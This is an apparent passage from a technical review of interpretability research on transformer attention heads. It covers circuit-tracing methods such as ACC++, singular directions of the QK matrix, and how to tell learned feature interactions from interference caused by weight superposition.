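To trace how heads influence one another, Franco and Crovella measure what each earlier head writes along these directions and keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for 70% of the total. They then repeat the procedure from each of those heads. Measuring only these directions reduces noise, because nearly every earlier head writes something that a later head can read. For two heads that copy names, this filtering made head 6 in layer 8 stand out, in agreement with an earlier study of the same task.

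They checked the traced connections by removing the signal from the residual stream. This barely changed the vector, whose cosine similarity to the original was generally above 0.999, but it almost always made the model worse at the task. Adding more of the signal improved performance. Agreement with the earlier study was only moderate. When the trace kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of its heads also appeared in that study, and it recovered 69% of the heads the study had identified.

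### Including the softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) introduces a successor method, ACC++, that directly addresses the competition between positions. It treats what each earlier component writes along each singular direction as a separate candidate signal. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after softmax, so a signal that raises all scores equally counts as contributing nothing. It then removes the strongest candidates one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. For models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, ACC++ first applies suitable rotations to the residual vectors.

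The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from the group's previous method. On the sentences with two names, the number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most signals use only one singular direction. In an automatic test of interpretability, a language model described each signal and then had to recognise it in new text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

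Removing a few signals can be enough to stop a head from attending to a token, even if those signals don't fully explain why it attended. Suppose three directions each contribute 3 to the matching token's lead in attention score over each of 1,000 distractors. With the total lead of 9, the match has an attention weight of 0.89. Removing one direction lowers the weight to 0.29. If the procedure stops when the weight falls below 0.3, it would report only that one signal, although all three contribute equally.

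### One-dimensional pairs or larger subspaces

Results from these methods conflict less than they seem to on whether queries and keys interact through many one-dimensional pairs or through a few larger subspaces, because the methods count different things. Several results, including the readable feature pairs in Haiku and the single directions that ACC++ usually finds, seem to favour one-dimensional pairs. The difficulties with QK diagonalization and the nine or ten dimensions for object identity favour larger subspaces.

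The number of feature pairs depends on the dictionary. If ten SAE features in the query and ten in the key all point mostly in the direction that a head reads, an attribution can list 100 pairs for a single one-dimensional interaction. Nine features for the order of the boxes would form 81 pairs in a subspace of two or three dimensions. The multiple-choice head in Haiku may be an example in a trained model. Its key matrix brings the features for different kinds of relevant content close together, and Luger and colleagues found the same for its query matrix. A long list of pairs may therefore describe a few general matches.

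A singular direction, in turn, isn't necessarily a separate interaction. If a head compares two vectors across a three-dimensional subspace and gives all three dimensions equal weight, it computes

$$q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2 + q_3 k_3,$$

and rotating both vectors together gives three different products with the same sum. The SVD has no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Singular vectors are also always perpendicular, so a head with more matches than dimensions can't have a separate singular direction for each of them. This matters little for the previous-token head in GPT-2 Small, which uses one dominant direction, but it matters a great deal for the head that detects repeated tokens.

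The heads that check whether statements are correct probably need large subspaces too, since they compare properties as different as colours and sums. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive in the heads that respond to agreement and mostly negative in those that respond to disagreement. This suggests that these heads compare the two positions in a general way rather than through unrelated pairs of features, although each prompt may involve only a few features.

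The text used for the analysis also affects the count. Makelov and colleagues described head 0 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small with just three matches. In the same head, Wynroe and Sharkey found that the most active pair matched a general "name" feature in the key with a query feature that doesn't depend on a particular name. Makelov's group could hardly have found this pair, because their templates always put names in the same places. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to apply them to the same heads on the same varied text and measure how well each reproduces the attention weights with a given number of dimensions.

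## Telling a learned interaction from interference

A decomposed attention score is a list of interactions between features, some of which exist only because interactions share parameters. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes each possible interaction with one number, calculated from the weights alone. With a dictionary of 24,576 features, a head in GPT-2 Small has about 604 million of these numbers. They all depend on the same parameters, about 98,000 in the head's query and key matrices, so training can't set each number separately.

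Researchers call these numbers virtual weights. A virtual weight can be large even if its two features never occur together in real text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore measures interactions in the QK circuit both from the weights alone and from the activity on a particular text. But an interaction that is active on real text could still be interference.

### Weight superposition

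Chris Olah explained how this interference arises in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Suppose a head should ideally connect query feature $p$ to key feature $r$ with strength $c_{pr}$. It can store this connection as the outer product of the two features' directions, so that the whole matrix is roughly

$$W_{QK} \approx \sum_{p,r} c_{pr}\, u_p u_r^\top.$$

Reading one connection from this matrix also picks up the others. A stored connection between $p'$ and $r'$ adds its own strength times

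$$(u_p \cdot u_{p'})\,(u_r \cdot u_{r'})$$

to the reading for $p$ and $r$. Olah calls this weight superposition.

Suppose a head has learned that pronouns attend to names and closing brackets attend to opening brackets, both with strength 5, and that quotation marks attend to speakers with strength 1. "Pronoun" and "closing bracket" overlap by 0.2, "name" and "opening bracket" overlap by 0.3, and all other pairs are orthogonal. The virtual weights, without the usual scaling, are as follows.

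| Query feature | Key: name | Key: opening bracket | Key: speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Closing bracket | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Quotation mark | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two strong connections add 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3 to each other. The entries of 2.5 are interference weights. Each shares its query feature with one strong connection and its key feature with the other, which gives 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.5. Both entries are larger than the learned connection between quotation marks and speakers. A head with so few features could cancel these entries, but a head with many more features than dimensions can't cancel all such entries.

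Olah also noted that interference between weights can be constructive, as it is in the entries of 5.3. At the time, interference between features always seemed harmful to him.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the weights for stored connections may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. In their example, two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, and the layer has to multiply each by 2. A single weight of 2 does this for both, whereas the sum of outer products would be 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4. Combining this way would be a problem for methods that split a model's weight matrices into a sum of parts.

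### A toy model with known connections

In an informal note, Olah and colleagues reinterpreted the compression network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network has to reproduce its input, so each feature should ideally connect only to itself, and any virtual weight between different features may be interference. They compressed 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions, and trained the network twice from different random starting points. The real connections, from each feature to itself, were clearly positive in both versions, but the interference weights in one version were unrelated to those in the other.

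A second network had a harder task, in which features had to activate other features. It compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions, and the task used only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections. The real connections and the interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models, so a simple cut-off could not separate them.

The researchers considered two definitions of an interference weight. One compares each virtual weight with the ideal weight it would have if the features didn't need to share dimensions. The other depends on whether removing the weight raises the loss. The two definitions can classify the same weight differently, because a connection that exists only because features share dimensions may still happen to lower the loss. Both take a lot of computation to apply to a large model, so the researchers also tried substitutes that are easier to compute,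 such as a weight's size or how often its two features are active together. They think interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a model's computation in general, rather than one prompt at a time.

Removing one weight at a time ignores what happens when several change together. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the second toy model, though they had to freeze the compression matrix to reproduce its behaviour. They then trained a ranking of all the virtual weights, aiming to make the network perform well however many of the top weights they kept. Keeping only the higher-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so interference weights do measurable harm, at least in this toy model.

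### Interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated the virtual weights, about 331 million in total, between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits.

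For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight makes the loss worse whenever it affects the prediction. If training could set each virtual weight separately, there would be no reason for this one to be large. A badly chosen set of features can't explain the result, because the weight connects tokens to logits, and neither needs a learned dictionary.

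The researchers scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities change without it, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it. Suppose a weight adds $w$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$. Removing the weight changes the loss by

$$\log\!\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-w})\right) + \begin{cases} w & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

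If $w = 2$ and $p_j = 0.01$, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.009 when $j$ is wrong and raises it by about 1.99 when $j$ is right. The weight helps on average if $j$ is the correct token in more than about 0.4% of cases. The weight from "IN" to "utions" can never help enough to offset the harm it does. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed up to a billion tokens to estimate their average effects.

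One reported finding is that helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected, but those of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages promote Arabic script.

Second, many virtual weights hardly matter. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, however, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.

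Third, removing interference doesn't leave a simple model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average effect, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would still require about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would make the remaining connections sparser.

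### Does this apply to attention scores?

The detailed examples in the main text are about connections to logits and transcoder features, but the study also covers the QK circuit. Nearly a third of the virtual weights connect a token or position in the query with one in the key. These QK weights were generally less effective and less helpful than those that act directly on logits, but Turner and colleagues found the same relationship between size, effectiveness and helpfulness.

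This is direct evidence that interference weights affect attention scores in a trained model, but only in a simple case. With a single layer, the residual stream that the heads read contains just one token embedding and one position embedding. Each head's score therefore has only four terms, so the noise from many active features can't build up. The study doesn't include QK connections between learned features such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The effectiveness estimates for QK weights are also approximate, partly because they treat repeated occurrences of a token as independent.

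The effect of a QK weight also depends on what the head would copy. Suppose the weight adds $w$ to the score of position $k$, which receives attention $a_k$. If removing it leaves the other scores unchanged, the head's output changes by

$$-\frac{a_k(1-e^{-w})}{1-a_k(1-e^{-w})}\,(o_k-\bar o),$$

where $o_k$ is what the head writes when it attends only to position $k$, and $\bar o$ is its actual output. If all positions would lead the head to write nearly the same thing, a large error in the score does no harm. One can't tell whether a QK interaction matters from the QK circuit alone.

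### Orthogonal features and widespread superposition

The features an attention head uses wouldn't interfere with one another in its scores if training made them orthogonal. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella investigate when this happens. They added an attention head to the compression network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and trained the two together. The network had to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key.

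Without the head, the features formed ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. With it, the two features that the head needed became orthogonal to all the others, and the head's matrix had only one large singular value, whose singular vectors lay along these two features. Franco and colleagues prove that, for fixed features, the best matrix for this task has rank 1, with singular vectors proportional to

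$$\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1.$$

Here $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the query and key features to match. $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x x^\top$ over all query features, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the corresponding sum over all key features. If the features point evenly in all directions, the singular vectors align exactly with $x_1$ and $y_1$. Otherwise, the inverse matrices correct for the overlap.

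The researchers attribute the orthogonality to two pressures during training. The head's singular vectors turn towards the features the head needs, and the features move apart because overlap makes the input harder to reconstruct. This second pressure may be weaker or uneven in a language model.

The true features of Pythia-160M are unknown, so the researchers couldn't check the alignment directly and tested a consequence of it instead. If features align with singular vectors, a few singular directions should account for most of a head's preference for one position over the others. They tested this on a sentence with two names, in heads that earlier work had linked to the task. The preference became concentrated during training, and one to four directions were typically enough to account for it. The concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept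 the singular values, so the low rank of the matrix alone doesn't explain it.

These results are compatible with widespread superposition. In the toy model, two features get their own dimensions, and the other 18 share the remaining eight. Those 18 features are more crowded than before, but the head doesn't depend on them.

The features active on one kind of text can also be nearly orthogonal to each other but overlap with features active on other text. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a network that represents two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Features are nearly orthogonal within each set but overlap between sets. A head could similarly show little interference on sentences about two names and much more on varied text.

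A real model also has many heads. Pythia-160M has 144, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions. If each head needed just ten query features that no other head used, there would be 1,440 features, too many to all be orthogonal. Heads could share features, but the toy model has only one head, so it doesn't show how training would allocate the limited dimensions among many heads.

When a head in the toy model had to match more pairs than it had dimensions, the most important pairs kept their own singular directions. The least important pairs mostly shared one direction, the one with the smallest singular value, where the head could fail to distinguish them. In Pythia, the directions that contributed most to attention often had small singular values. A direction that contributes most to attention may therefore contain several features.

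### Interference that helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference between features can help when the features are correlated. Suppose two features always occur together at equal strength, and their vectors point in the same direction with length $1/\sqrt{2}$. When both features have value 1, reading either one gives ½ from the feature itself and ½ from the other, which add up to the correct value. With this interference, each feature needs only half the usual squared length.

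In one study, compression networks learned to record which of 10,000 words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. In one network, "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". The network reconstructs "Beatles" very poorly when it is the only word in the input, but other words related to the band improve the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles". When those related words appear without "Beatles", a negative offset and a ReLU suppress the false positive for "Beatles".

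Networks relied more on this kind of interference when they had few dimensions or trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. In a smaller experiment with 12 correlated features, a network with a ReLU arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. This helps explain why *Toy Models of Superposition* found that networks keep correlated features orthogonal when they have room and otherwise place them side by side.

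*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because concepts are related. In an attention head, a query for "Christmas" might also match a key that contains "December". This could be useful if passages about December often contain information relevant to Christmas. But attention scores have no ReLU to remove the false matches. Prieto and colleagues studied words within one passage, not attention heads, so how often this kind of interference helps attention remains to be tested.

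### Four criteria for a real interaction

Researchers could call an interaction real because it is large, has a causal effect, lowers the training loss, or survives in a wider model. Each of these criteria fails in some cases.

Size is the easiest to measure, but it would favour "utions" after "IN". It is also misleading for a feature in Turner and colleagues' model that is active at line breaks. This feature responds to a combination of the current token and earlier code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which suggests that it detects position in the text, but position affects it both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Its most helpful direct weights include negative ones from spaces, which prevent it from activating on the wrong tokens.

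Causal tests can show that a connection affects the output but not that the effect is useful. For example, some virtual weights of the European-language feature affect the output but are harmful. A causal test can also miss a learned interaction if another component does the same job. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which removing any one of several components doesn't destroy a behaviour, although restoring any one of them is enough to restore it. Patching in activations from another input can falsely suggest a learned interaction, because it may change the model's behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

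The effect on training loss is the closest measure of whether an interaction is useful, but it can underestimate connections that back each other up. Suppose two learned connections each add 10 to the true match's lead over 1,000 distractors. Removing both lowers the match's attention weight from almost 1 to 0.001, but removing only one lowers it to 0.96, so each connection looks nearly dispensable when tested alone. By this measure, helpful interference also counts as real, such as a match between "Christmas" and "December" that arises only because the two features share dimensions. This is correct if "real" means useful, but not if it means that the connection would exist without shared parameters.

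A wider model tests the second meaning more directly, because it has more room to represent features separately. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) supports the basic idea, since spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons reduced interference and improved performance. However, a wider model may solve the task differently. With more heads, for example, it might not need the cancellation in Conerly, Jermyn and Olah's two-head solution for skip-trigrams, even though the original model depends on it. Olah and colleagues point out that further training of a wider model may also add connections that the original never represented, or create new superposition in the extra space.

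Comparing models trained from different random starting points is a less demanding alternative, but correlated features could produce the same helpful interference in every model. Olah and colleagues also had to avoid toy tasks in which two networks learned the same arrangement of features, because the networks' interference weights then matched too.

For attention, one could combine the loss criterion with Wynroe and Sharkey's trainable mask on feature pairs. Their mask is trained to reproduce the original attention weights, so it keeps any interference that noticeably changes them. Training it instead to lower the model's prediction loss, with a small penalty for each pair kept, could remove harmful interactions and test the others together rather than one at a time, but the mask would still keep interference that helps prediction.
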